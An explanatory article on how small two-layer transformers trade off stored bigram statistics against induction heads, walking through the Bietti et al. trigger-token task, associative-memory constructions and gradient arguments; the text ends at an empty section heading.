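# Stored bigram statistics and induction heads: how they compete in two-layer transformers, and what happens when the tokens change

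## Bigram statistics, induction heads and the parts of a transformer

A transformer language model can predict the next word from statistics stored in its weights or by copying from earlier in the same text. The two methods give different predictions when, for example, a paper on embryology always has "crest" after "neural" but the training data mostly had "network" there. The stored statistic is a *global bigram*, a next-word probability that is the same for every text. "Neural crest" is an *in-context bigram*, a pattern specific to this text, so the model can get it only from the text itself. The mechanism that copies it is called an *induction head*.

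Real prose has many such recurring pairs. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2024) gives the examples of "Avada Kedavra" in texts about Harry Potter and "neural network" in texts about machine learning. Since 2023, researchers have trained very small transformers on artificial sequences that contain both kinds of bigram. They want to know which kind the network learns first, which weight matrices hold it, and when the stored statistics cause a wrong prediction even though the context determines the right one.

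### Tokens and bigram models

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or, in small experiments, single characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. A *bigram model*, also called a Markov chain, predicts each token from only the token directly before it. It consists of a table of probabilities π_b(j|i) that token j comes next when the current token is i. One can estimate these probabilities by counting. If "neural" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus and "network" follows it 800 times, then π_b(network|neural) = 0.8. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the wider family of n-gram models, which use counts of a word together with the n − 1 words before it.

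The table has one entry for "crest" after "neural", averaged over all the training texts, and it may be 0.01. The right value for the embryology paper is 1, so no single table can be right for both that paper and the training texts as a whole.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer first replaces each token i by an *embedding*, a vector w_E(i) of d numbers. In the simplest design it then adds a second vector p_t that encodes the position t. With z_t for the token at position t, the starting vector is

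x_t = w_E(z_t) + p_t.

Every later part of the network adds its own output to this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running sum the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because the parts add to the vector, it can carry several pieces of information at once, such as which token is at a position and which one came before it. The induction head depends on the vector carrying both.

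*Attention* moves information from one position to another. An attention head has four matrices: query, key, value and output. To update position t, the head computes a query W_Q x_t and compares it with a key W_K x_s for every position s up to and including t. The dot product of query and key is the score of s. The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

α_ts = exp(score_ts) / Σ_r exp(score_tr).

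The head uses these weights to sum the value vectors W_V x_s, multiplies the sum by the output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at t. A head *attends* to a position when much of the weight falls there. The queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and the values and output matrix determine what it adds to the residual stream from them. Jurafsky and Martin also divide each score by the square root of the key vector's dimension to keep the scores in a workable range. Large models run many heads in parallel in each layer.

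A *feed-forward layer* works on one position at a time. It usually multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix: FFN(x) = W_2 ReLU(W_1 x), leaving out constant terms. A rule such as "after *neural*, expect *network*" needs only the current token, so this layer is a plausible place to store it.

After the last layer, the network takes the dot product of the final vector x_t with an output embedding w_U(j) for each token j in the vocabulary. The result, ξ_j = w_U(j) · x_t, is the *logit* of j, and a softmax over all the logits gives the predicted probabilities. A token whose logit is higher than another's by Δ is e^Δ times as probable. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum (exactly, if one leaves out the normalisation steps of full-size models), and the stored statistics and the copying mechanism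 each contribute a term. Suppose the stored statistics contribute log π_b, where π_b is 0.8 for "network" and 0.01 for "crest". The two logits then differ by log 80, about 4.4, and the induction head reverses the prediction only if it adds over 4.4 more to the logit of "crest" than to that of "network".

Training starts from random weights. The *cross-entropy* loss at a position is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0 for a certain and correct prediction and about 4.6 when the model gave the right token 1%. *Gradient descent* works out how the average loss changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

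W ← W − η ∇L(W),

where η is the step size. If a model can use nothing but the current token, its loss is lowest when its probabilities equal π_b(j|i). Training on next-token prediction therefore pushes such a model towards the bigram table, although nobody ever writes the table down for it.

### Models with no layers and with one layer

Elhage and colleagues analyzed small transformers in order of depth, leaving out the feed-forward layers to keep the algebra manageable. With no attention layers either, the model embeds the current token and converts the result directly into logits. At best, it can approximate the logarithm of the bigram probabilities. Larger models keep this direct path, and Elhage and colleagues observed that it often supplies pairs that general rules of grammar would not predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

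One attention layer adds *skip-trigrams*, in which an earlier token A and the current token B together raise the probability of a next token C. This already permits a crude form of copying. Most heads in the one-layer models studied attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raised the probability of those same tokens. Which tokens count as plausible is learned from the training data, so in the embryology paper such a head would copy "crest" after "neural" only if training had already linked the two words. These heads also produce odd errors, because where a head reads is computed separately from what it writes. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

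### The induction head, step by step

Take the sequence [a, b, …, a], with "neural" as a and "crest" as b. The model should predict b.

The first layer contains a *previous-token head*. Its queries and keys match on position, so every position attends to the one directly before it, regardless of which token is there. At the position of b, the head reads a and adds the vector W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(a) to the residual stream, where the superscript gives the layer. This vector encodes that the previous token is a. The two matrices turn the embedding of a into a different vector, so the next layer can distinguish a position that follows token a from one that holds it. The residual stream at b now contains both the embedding of b and the vector added by the head.

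The induction head itself is in the second layer. It forms its query from the current token, a, at the end of the sequence. Its key matrix matches a with the "preceded by a" information stored at b's position, so that position gets the highest score. The head copies b from there, and its output matrix converts the copy into b's output embedding, which raises the logit of b. According to Elhage and colleagues, this works because the head computes its keys from tokens one place back, so a search for a finds the position just after the earlier a.

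When a has not occurred before, the heads they examined attended to a special token at the start of the text and contributed almost nothing. If a has occurred several times with different successors, a head that matches on the token alone spreads its attention over all of them. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) avoids this ambiguity in its formal version of the task by defining the correct answer as the token after the most recent earlier occurrence.

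These steps don't depend on which tokens a and b are. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics from training could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish induction heads from stored statistics on this basis, writing that the heads are "*not* memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics". That describes the ideal circuit, but a second-layer key matrix can also learn the match between a and "preceded by a" for only some tokens, and then the head fails on the rest.

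### Why the circuit needs two layers

In a one-layer model, the key at b depends only on b and its position, so it contains no information about the token before b. A query for a can find the earlier a, but the head would then copy a instead of b. In a two-layer model, the first layer adds information about the preceding a to the position of b, so a second-layer head can find b and copy it.

A large enough single layer can get round this on short sequences, and Sanford and colleagues worked out how large it must be. Let h be the number of heads, m the embedding dimension and p the number of bits of precision. For a one-layer transformer to solve the task on sequences of length n, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to n. Two layers can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision of order log n, provided the vocabulary has no more than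 n tokens.

Their proof uses a puzzle from communication theory. Alice holds k bits, Bob holds a number between 1 and k, and Bob must learn the bit at that position from a single message sent by Alice. No scheme can guarantee this with fewer than k bits. The proof interleaves Bob's markers with Alice's bits in a sequence of 2k + 1 tokens, with a question mark just before the bit Bob wants and another at the end. A transformer that solves the induction task outputs the wanted bit at the last position. In a single attention layer, that output comes from weighted sums that split into terms Alice can compute and terms Bob can compute. Alice can add up her terms and send the totals in a message whose length is proportional to hmp. Since the message needs at least k bits, hmp must grow with k, and so with n. The terms no longer split this way with two layers, because the first layer has already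 mixed Bob's markers into the vectors at Alice's positions.

Other circuits can also implement induction. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm for models that keep position embeddings in the residual stream, and Wang and Sato construct an induction head from three layers with no position information. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can also go beyond matching a single token and represent the corresponding mechanism for Markov chains of any order k, in which the next token depends on the last k tokens.

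### The history before 2023

Two papers from the AI company Anthropic, published in December 2021 and March 2022, established the circuit. In the first, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by reading the weights of a two-layer model. That method is hard to apply to large networks, so in the second, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

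Olsson and colleagues then followed 34 transformers through training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, visible as a bump in the loss curve. In-context learning, measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, improved sharply in the same period. When they changed the architecture so that the bump came at a different time, the timing of the heads' formation and of the improvement changed with it.

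From this they argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without feed-forward layers, and mainly correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) has since added some causal evidence for larger models by setting the output of all induction heads to zero. On synthetic token sequences, language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level, and a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. However, predicting such sequences is close to what induction heads do by definition, so the result is weaker evidence about in-context learning in general.

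The sudden drop in loss also appears in small models. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), it happened as the circuit formed. Before the drop, the first-layer heads lowered the loss through their direct effect on the output. At the end of training, cutting that direct effect reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so the model had evidently learned some simpler solution first.

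The other ingredient of the later theory is the *associative memory*, a store that returns one item of a pair when given the other. It is much older than transformers. According to The Gradient's *Don’t Forget About Associative Memories*, the computing version goes back to Karl Steinbuch's Lernmatrix of 1961, a design for magnetic hardware. *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) proposed a network as an improvement on the hologram, then a popular model of memory. Willshaw later explained that the group in Edinburgh wanted devices that neural tissue could implement and that spread each item over the whole store.

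Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, replaced Steinbuch's matrix with one that adds up products of signals. For each pair of key and data vectors, the memory multiplies every component of one by every component of the other and adds the resulting table, called an outer product, to a single matrix. Multiplying this matrix by a key returns the matching data. Recall is perfect up to scale if the keys are orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Otherwise the answer also contains parts of the other stored items, which Kohonen called crosstalk. The scheme tolerates a good deal of damage. In his simulation, 4,000 randomly connected memory elements held two superimposed patterns of 140 points each, and part of a pattern was enough to recover most of the whole.

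In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) combined the two lines of work. They interpreted the weight matrices of a two-layer transformer as memories of this kind, and trained it on sequences in which a few tokens have successors that change from one sequence to the next.

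## The 2023 task and its solution by stored associations

### How a sequence is made

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a word followed from general statistics or from the text itself. Bietti and colleagues generated their own sequences so that they knew which kind of bigram had produced each token. They took their statistics from tiny Shakespeare, a small file of Shakespeare's plays, and treated each character as a token. The file has N = 65 distinct characters: 26 capitals, 26 lower-case letters and 13 others, such as the space and punctuation marks.

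Four distributions define the task:

- π_u gives the overall frequency of each character.
- π_b(j|i) is the global bigram, the frequency with which character j follows character i in the plays.
- π_q gives the probability that a character becomes a trigger token, whose successor is then the same throughout one sequence.
- π_o gives the probability that a character becomes the output token of a trigger, that is, its successor in that sequence. It may depend on the trigger.

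The generating program works in four steps.

1. It chooses K trigger tokens q_1, …, q_K. Fixed triggers are the same in all sequences, usually the K most frequent characters. For random triggers, the program draws K different characters from π_q anew for each sequence. The experiments mostly set π_q = π_u, so a common letter is a trigger more often than a rare one.
2. For each trigger q_k it draws an output token o_k from π_o. Two triggers may get the same output. In most of the experiments π_o is uniform, so every symbol has probability 1/65.
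3. It draws the first token from π_u.
4. It draws each later token j from a distribution that depends on the token i before it:

p_n(j|i) = π_b(j|i) if i is not a trigger,

p_n(j|i) = 1 if i = q_k and j = o_k, and 0 for every other j after q_k.

The index n numbers the sequences, because the triggers' successors differ between them.

Suppose that K = 2, the triggers are "e" and "t", and the program has drawn "x" as the output for "e" and "m" as the output for "t". It draws "h" as the first token. Since "h" is not a trigger, the next token comes from π_b(·|h), where "e" is likely. After "e" the program must write "x". It then draws "p" after "x", "r" after "p" and "e" after "r", and has to write "x" again. Continuing in this way gives

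h e x p r e x t m e x t m.

Seven of the twelve transitions came from the Shakespeare statistics and five from the triggers. In the next sequence, the output for "e" might be "K". With random triggers, "e" might instead be an ordinary token in that sequence, followed by other tokens in their usual proportions.

A model can only guess the first "x", and a guess is right one time in 65. From the second "e" onwards, the answer appears earlier in the sequence. In-context accuracy counts only these later predictions, which in the example are the second and third "x" and the second "m". The real sequences have 256 tokens, so a frequent trigger occurs many times.

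The triggers make copying useful for prediction. Wang and Sato point out that a pure bigram model seldom produces consistent repeated patterns, so training on its sequences would not lead to an induction head. If the program draws that same trigger as the output for a trigger, the sequence repeats the character to the end. With uniform outputs, this happens with probability 1/65 for each trigger, and such a sequence is easy to predict even without an induction head.

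### Two layers against one

The first experiment used a fairly standard transformer with two layers, each with one attention head and a non-linear feed-forward layer. With uniform outputs, Bietti and colleagues measured in-context accuracy of over 99% for fixed triggers and 95% for random triggers. A one-layer model reached only about 55%.

Fifty-five per cent is still far above chance. One layer can probably reach that by predicting characters that are unusually frequent in the sequence. Because each trigger's output is drawn uniformly, it is usually a character that is rare in Shakespeare, and it then appears after every occurrence of the trigger. With only a few triggers, this strategy will often give the right answer without linking the output to its trigger.

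The theorem of Sanford and colleagues, by which the size of a one-layer transformer must grow with the length of the sequence, doesn't explain the gap, because it doesn't rule out a one-layer solution here. In their measure, one head with 128 dimensions and 32-bit numbers has a size of 1 × 128 × 32 = 4,096, and the sequences have only 256 tokens. The 55% measures only what training found. Bietti and colleagues say only that the gap may be related to the difficulty of modelling interactions between three tokens with one attention layer.

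The attention patterns confirmed that the two-layer model had learned an induction head. In the first layer, every position attended to the one before it. When the triggers were always "a" and "t" in training, the second-layer head attended mainly to characters that had followed an earlier "a" or "t", and it was inactive for other repeated characters. After training with random triggers, it was active for every repeated character, whether or not that character was a trigger in the current sequence. With fixed triggers, the attention layer itself had therefore stored which tokens were triggers.

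### A matrix as a sum of associations

To describe where such a list could be, Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as an associative memory, a sum of outer products like Kohonen's. Multiplying a single outer product v u^T by a vector x gives v (u · x), which is the stored vector v scaled by how well x matches u. The whole memory is

W = Σ_ij α_ij v_j u_i^T.

Here u_i is the embedding of an input i, v_j is the embedding of an output j, and α_ij is the strength of the association between them. Computing v_j^T W u_i reads the strength back. If the u vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same holds for the v vectors, every other term is zero and the product is exactly α_ij. In a transformer, this product can be an attention score, where the two vectors are a query and a key, or a logit, where they are an output embedding and the final vector.

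Ordinary gradient descent produces such sums. Bietti and colleagues prove that if the embeddings stay fixed and the loss is cross-entropy, each step on a matrix between them adds multiples of the outer products w_U(j) w_E(i)^T. After any number of steps, the matrix is a multiple of its random starting value plus a sum of the form above.

The model uses 386 vectors, one for each of 65 input tokens, 65 output tokens and 256 positions. They can't all be orthogonal, because a space of d = 128 dimensions has room for at most 128 mutually orthogonal vectors. Random vectors are close enough to orthogonal for many purposes. Suppose every entry is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The squared length of a vector is then a sum of d squares that average 1/d each, so it is close to 1. The dot product of two different vectors is a sum of d products, each with mean 0 and variance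 1/d², so its variance is 1/d. Its typical size is therefore 1/√d, which is about 0.088 for d = 128 and half that for d = 512.

These small overlaps cause the interference that Kohonen called crosstalk. Suppose a memory holds the pair (e, x) with strength 1, along with other pairs of strength 1. When one reads the score for (e, x), every other stored pair (i, j) adds an error of

(v_x · v_j)(u_i · u_e).

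If the other pair is (e, r), it shares the input "e", so the second factor is about 1. The first is about 0.088, which makes the error about 0.088. If the other pair is (t, m), both factors are about 0.088 and the error is 0.088², or about 0.008. The errors have random signs, so they partly cancel.

In a memory where each of the 65 tokens has exactly one partner, the 64 unrelated pairs together change the correct score of 1 by about √64 × 0.008, or 0.06. A wrong partner's score should ideally be 0, but is typically about 0.14 in size. This error is larger because the wrong combination (e, m) shares its input with one stored pair, (e, x), and its output with another, (t, m). The highest of the 64 wrong scores is usually only about a third, so the memory still returns the right partner.

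A plain linear memory with 128 dimensions can hold many more one-to-one pairs than 65 tokens require. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a sharp limit, for large dimension d, on the number p of such pairs that a matrix can recall, p log p / d² = 1/2. With the natural logarithm and d = 128, this comes to about 1,160 pairs. The limit applies to matrices whose entries can be chosen freely, so an equally weighted sum of outer products shouldn't be expected to reach it. Later kinds of associative memory hold more by changing the interaction function, as *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) recounts.

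### The simplified model

In a full transformer, the embeddings and all the matrices change together during training, so it is hard to tell what any one matrix has stored. Bietti and colleagues therefore built a simpler version with two layers, each with one attention head, and a single linear feed-forward matrix, W_F, after the second layer. They left out the normalisation layers.

They froze three groups of weights:

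- The token embeddings w_E, the output embeddings w_U and the position embeddings p_t keep their random starting values.
- The query matrices W_Q^1 and W_Q^2 are identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged.
- The matrices W_V^1, W_O^1 and W_V^2 also keep their random starting values.

Training changed only W_K^1, W_K^2, W_O^2 and W_F. With d = 128, each matrix has 128 × 128 entries, so the four have 65,536 in total. Each training step used 512 fresh sequences of 256 tokens, so the model never had a finite set of sequences to memorise.

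Because the query matrix is the identity, the attention score from position t to an earlier position s is x_t^T W_K x_s. This is exactly the form of a lookup in an associative memory, and W_K alone determines which query goes with which key.

Multiplying a vector by one of the frozen random matrices gives a new vector of about the same length that is nearly orthogonal to the original and to all the other embeddings. Bietti and colleagues call this *remapping*. It makes the previous-token head's vector W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(e) distinct from the embedding of "e" without any training.

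To check whether the result applies to ordinary transformers, in which far less is frozen, Bietti and colleagues also trained a version with all parameters trainable, including the embeddings, a non-linear feed-forward layer and normalisation. The loss, the in-context accuracy and the stored associations developed much as in the simplified model. With four heads per layer, the previous-token behaviour came mostly from one first-layer head, but the induction behaviour was spread over several second-layer heads. The simple circuit therefore still forms in a more realistic model, but one can no longer identify a single matrix for each step.

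### The constructed solution, matrix by matrix

Bietti and colleagues wrote down weights that solve the task. The sequence from above, cut off at the second "e", shows how they work:

h e x p r e.

The model is at position 6 and should predict "x".

**W_K^1 finds the previous position.** It stores each position together with the one before it:

W_K^1 = Σ p_t p_{t−1}^T, summed over t = 2, …, 256.

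At position 3, where "x" is, the query contains p_3 and the key at position 2 contains p_2. Their score is about 1, and the other scores are close to 0. The head therefore attends to position 2 more than to the others and adds the remapped "e", W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(e), to the residual stream at position 3. Token identities affect the scores only through small overlaps.

A score of 1 is too weak. At position 256, the softmax would give the previous token a weight of exp(1)/(exp(1) + 255), or about 1%. Multiplying the whole matrix by 10 raises the weight to exp(10)/(exp(10) + 255), or about 99%, ignoring the overlaps, which grow by the same factor. Bietti and colleagues note that this kind of rescaling can sharpen both attention layers.

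**W_K^2 matches the trigger.** It pairs each possible trigger with its own remapped version:

W_K^2 = Σ w_E(k) (W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k))^T, summed over the triggers k in Q.

For fixed triggers, Q is the set of those K tokens. For random triggers, it is every token that π_q can produce, here all 65. At position 6 the query contains w_E(e), and the only key with the remapped "e" is at position 3, so the head attends there. With fixed triggers, the sum has no term for a character that is never a trigger, so that character's earlier occurrences get no special score. This agrees with the attention patterns, in which the head trained on "a" and "t" was inactive for other characters.

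**W_O^2 writes the copied token as a logit.** The second-layer head reads position 3 through the frozen value matrix and gets W_V^2 w_E(x). The output matrix turns this into the output embedding of "x":

W_O^2 = Σ w_U(k) (W_V^2 w_E(k))^T, summed over all 65 tokens k.

The result points along w_U(x), so it raises the logit of "x" and leaves the other logits almost unchanged. The matrix has to cover the whole vocabulary because any token can be an output.

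**W_F holds the global bigrams.** It connects every current token i with every possible next token j and uses the logarithm of the probability as the strength:

W_F = Σ_ij log π_b(j|i) w_U(j) w_E(i)^T.

If the current token is "h", W_F adds about log π_b(j|h) to the logit of each j. The softmax turns these logits back into the probabilities π_b(j|h), as the task requires after a token that is not a trigger.

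Many character pairs, such as "q" followed by a capital, never occur in the plays. Their probability is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the model could never predict such a pair even if the sequence contained it twenty times. Uniform outputs produce many such pairs. Wang and Sato avoid the problem in their own version by replacing the zero with a small threshold ε. They also observe that log π_b is never positive, so the stored statistics can only lower a token's logit. The sign is partly a convention, because adding the same constant to all the logits after a given token changes none of the probabilities. W_F affects the probabilities only by lowering some tokens' logits more than others.

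Interference is a bigger problem for W_F than for the other matrices. W_F holds 65 × 65 = 4,225 strengths, whose logarithms may well be around −5. Each entry shares its input token with 64 others, and reading it picks up errors from them that add up to roughly √64 × 0.088 × 5, or 3.5, which is large for a logit. The entries that share its output token add about the same amount of error. Taken literally, the formula would therefore give rather inaccurate bigram probabilities at d = 128. Bietti and colleagues don't calculate these errors; they assume that d is large enough.

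A trained W_F can correct for the overlaps between the random vectors. Sixty-five random vectors in 128 dimensions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, so some set of strengths α_ij always reproduces every finite log π_b(j|i) exactly. These strengths differ from the logarithms because they also have to cancel the overlaps. When W_F is trained by itself on the current token, the loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum and gradient descent can approach the right values.

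Bietti and colleagues trained the simplified model with three random triggers and computed every score v_j^T W u_i for the induction head's matrices. The pairs intended by the construction had the highest scores. Some were weaker than others, especially for late positions in W_K^1 and for some triggers in W_K^2, where the strengths seemed to correspond to how often a character is a trigger. The model learns these associations in stages, and it learns the global bigrams before the induction head is complete.

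### Where the construction leaves a conflict

The copied token and the stored statistics reach the output by addition. At the second "e", the logit of a token j is approximately

ξ_j = log π_b(j|e) + c · [j = x],

where c is the strength of the copy and the bracket is 1 if j is "x" and 0 otherwise. W_F cannot tell that "e" is a trigger in this sequence. It adds the same values after every "e", and they favour the usual successors of "e" in Shakespeare.

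When the triggers are fixed, the model can simply omit their rows from W_F, that is, all the terms in which i is in Q. Only the induction head then contributes to the logits after a trigger. Omitting these rows doesn't hurt predictions on the training sequences, because a fixed trigger is never followed by its ordinary successors there. The copied token also passes W_F almost unchanged, because the head writes it as an output embedding, which is nearly orthogonal to the input embeddings that W_F responds to.

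When triggers are random, their rows can't be removed from W_F, because any of the 65 characters can be a trigger and W_F would end up empty. Keeping the rows can cause errors whether or not a character is a trigger. W_F still favours the usual successors of "e" when "e" is a trigger. If "e" is an ordinary token and "r" happened to follow it earlier, the induction head still copies "r" and makes it too probable.

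The model would have to judge from the sequence whether "e" is a trigger, and the copied token itself is useful evidence. Suppose "e" is a trigger in one sequence out of five, and it has occurred once before, followed by j. The probability that "e" is a trigger is then

(0.2/65) / (0.2/65 + 0.8 π_b(j|e)).

If j is "x" and π_b(x|e) is 0.001, this gives about 79%, and the model should copy. If j is a more common successor with a probability of 0.02, it gives only 16%, and a space, which follows "e" 30% of the time, is the better prediction. A good rule would therefore be to copy when the copied token is unlikely under the bigram statistics.

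Bietti and colleagues saw something similar in their trained models. The model often predicted the induction head's token, but when that token was also among the global bigram's top predictions, the model tended to follow the global bigram instead. They report this as an observation and give no figure for how often it happened.

How the model makes this choice is less clear. A linear W_F can add one set of logits for the current token and another for the copied token, but it can't store a separate response to the combination of the two. Bietti and colleagues suggest that W_F may learn a more complicated mapping that also uses the output of W_O^2, in which case it would no longer hold just the table of log π_b. A non-linear feed-forward layer, like the ones in the first experiment, can respond to combinations.

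The same ambiguity probably explains part of the difference between 95% accuracy with random triggers and over 99% with fixed ones. If "e" is a trigger and the program has drawn a fairly common successor as its output, even the best possible predictor will sometimes predict a space at the second "e". In the example with a probability of 0.02, it would switch to the right token once the same pair had occurred twice. So some of the 5% error with random triggers may be unavoidable for any model.

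## Why the global bigrams are learned before the induction head

When Bietti and colleagues trained all four matrices of the simplified model together, the loss on ordinary tokens fell quickly early on, but the loss on the triggers' output tokens took longer to fall. The gradients explain most of this difference. W_F has a clean input from the start and doesn't depend on any other matrix, whereas W_K^1 and W_K^2 get no useful gradient until other parts of the induction head have begun to work.

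### The gradient for W_F

Consider a matrix W that converts the current token i directly into logits, ξ_k = w_U(k)^T W w_E(i), with fixed embeddings. Let p̂(k|i) be the probability that the model gives to token k after i. If the token that actually comes next is y, the loss is −log p̂(y|i), and its derivative with respect to the logit of k is

p̂(k|i) − [k = y],

where the bracket is 1 if k is y and 0 otherwise. The logit ξ_k in turn changes with W at the rate w_U(k) w_E(i)^T. Multiplying the two and averaging over the data gives Lemma 1 of Bietti and colleagues:

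∇L(W) = Σ_i Σ_k p(i) (p̂(k|i) − p(k|i)) w_U(k) w_E(i)^T.

Here p(i) is the frequency of token i, and p(k|i) is the true probability that k follows it. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a step strengthens the association between i and k if the model's probability for k after i is too low, and weakens it if that probability is too high.

Suppose "h" makes up 5% of the text and "e" follows it 40% of the time. A model that starts from W = 0 gives every character a probability of 1/65, or about 0.015. The first step then adds η × 0.05 × (0.4 − 0.015), or about 0.019η, to the association between "h" and "e". It subtracts about 0.0008η from the association between "h" and any character that never follows it. After this step, the usual successors of "h" have the highest logits. Because the loss is convex, further steps bring p̂ closer to p, and the steps get smaller as the difference shrinks.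 Frequent tokens have a larger p(i), so the model learns their successors sooner.

In the full model, the input to W_F also contains a position vector and the outputs of both attention layers. Attention is nearly uniform at the start of training, so these outputs are averages over many tokens and contain little information about the next token. The current token's embedding, in contrast, is not averaged. Bietti and colleagues therefore expect W_F to behave much as in Lemma 1 early in training, though they argue this only informally.

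With random triggers, the table that W_F learns from the current token alone differs slightly from π_b, the Shakespeare bigram statistics. If "e" is a trigger in a fifth of its occurrences and the outputs are uniform over the 65 characters, the probability of k after "e", averaged over sequences, is 0.8 π_b(k|e) + 0.2/65, which makes the distribution slightly flatter than π_b.

### Learning from a mixed input

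The output matrix of the induction head, W_O^2, has no such clean input. At the start, it gets an average over the whole sequence, in which the token worth copying is one of up to 256. Lemma 2 of Bietti and colleagues shows how gradient descent can still find it. Let the input be any vector x, and let y be the right answer. The same derivation, with the terms grouped by answer, gives

∇L(W) = Σ_k p(y=k) w_U(k) (μ̂_k − μ_k)^T.

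μ_k is the average input over cases where the right answer is k. μ̂_k is the average of x weighted by the probability the model assigns to k, E[p̂(k|x) x] / p(y=k). Before training, the model assigns every token the same probability. If the N answers are also equally frequent, μ̂_k equals the average input x̄, and the first step adds (η/N) w_U(k) (μ_k − x̄)^T for every k. Any part of the input whose average doesn't depend on the answer cancels out of μ_k − x̄.

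In their example, the input is the embedding of the answer plus an irrelevant position vector, x = w_E(y) + p_t, where t is random. The average position vector is the same for every answer, so it cancels. After one step, the logit of k is approximately

(η/N) ([k = y] − 1/N).

For N = 65 this is 0.015η for the right token and −0.0002η for every other token, whatever the position. The model classifies almost perfectly after a single step. This result assumes unlimited data and enough dimensions for the random vectors to be nearly orthogonal.

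### Three steps to an induction head

Theorem 3 extends this argument to the whole induction head. The proof assumes a single trigger and takes all distributions to be uniform over the N tokens. The trigger occurs once earlier in the sequence and again at the last position, T, where the model has to predict the output token that follows. The matrices W_O^2, W_K^2 and W_K^1 start at zero and take one gradient step each, in that order.

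W_O^2 is trained first. The second-layer attention is uniform, so the input to W_O^2 is the average of the copies from all positions, each with weight 1/T. In sequences whose answer is "x", the token after the first trigger is always "x", whereas across all sequences it is equally likely to be any token. The rest of the input has the same average in both cases, apart from traces of the output token that the first layer has spread to later positions. By Lemma 2, the step therefore connects the copied version of each token with its own output embedding, at a strength of about η/(NT), or η/16,640 for 65 tokens and 256 positions.

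The model can now turn a copied token into a logit, but its predictions are still close to random because it copies every token in the sequence with equal weight. The traces from the first layer also produce unwanted associations. Their strength is τη/(NT), where τ is the expected sum of 1/t from the position of the output token to the end. If the output token is halfway through the sequence, τ is about 0.7, so the unwanted associations are nearly as strong as the useful ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest that training may remove the unwanted ones once the attention layers focus on the right tokens.

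W_K^2 needs W_O^2 to have taken its step. At W_K^2 = 0, the gradient for W_K^2 is a sum over positions t and tokens k of terms that contain

(w_U(k)^T W_O^2 W_V^2 x_t) · (x_t − x̄) x_T^T.

The first factor measures how much attention to position t would raise the logit of k. If W_O^2 is zero, this factor is zero everywhere and W_K^2 doesn't change. After the first step, the factor is clearly positive where position t holds k, so the step on W_K^2 raises the attention score between the trigger at the end of the sequence and the position of the correct output.

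For the second layer to attend to that position in other sequences, W_K^2 must respond to the trigger in the position's key. The model has no previous-token head yet, but uniform attention in the first layer adds the average of all tokens so far to every position. The trigger's share of this average is zero before the trigger occurs, largest at the trigger and the output token directly after it, and then falls as 1/t. The key at the output's position therefore contains more of the trigger than an average key, by an amount of order 1/T. Averaged over many sequences, this small excess is enough to associate each trigger with its own remapped version, as the construction requires.

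Learning W_K^1 depends on both of the other matrices. After the second step, the induction head attends to every position from the first trigger onwards, because the first layer's average at each of these positions includes the trigger. Bietti and colleagues note that the model is then likely to predict the trigger itself, which is usually wrong. The first layer therefore has to attend to the previous token instead of averaging over many tokens.

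For a position t that attends to an earlier position s, the gradient contains a product of two numbers. One comes from W_O^2 and measures how much the token at t supports the right answer. The other comes from W_K^2 and measures how well the token at s matches the final trigger. If either matrix is still zero, the product is zero. Both numbers are large when t holds the output token and s holds the trigger, and s is then always t − 1, wherever the trigger appears in the sequence. The gradient step therefore associates each position with the one before it, which creates the previous-token head. The strength of this association is proportional to the probability that the first trigger is at t − 1, divided by t, so it is weaker for late positions.

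### Limits of the theorem

The calculation for Theorem 3 leaves out W_F, so the theorem doesn't prove anything about the competition between stored bigrams and copying. Bietti and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that W_F will already have learned the bigrams before the three steps begin. They also choose the order of the steps themselves. The theorem shows that this order works, and the factors of zero show why the attention matrices can't be trained first when everything starts at zero.

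The proof uses the population loss, an average over unlimited data, while real training uses finite batches. It also updates each matrix in a single step, whereas the experiments update all of them at every iteration. The second step uses only the first layer's output as the key, and the third replaces the second-layer softmax with a linear approximation.

The theorem's guarantee also requires a large vocabulary. In the second step, the right association has a strength of order 1/T, but the bound on the error is of order T/N, so the vocabulary size N must be much larger than T². In the experiments, N is 65 and T is 256, which makes N far smaller than T² (65,536). Bietti and colleagues call one part of the bound crude and say a finer analysis could improve it. However, other error terms are of order 1/N, which may also exceed 1/T for these values. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee success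 in the experimental setting, even if the mechanism is the same.

### The learning order in experiments

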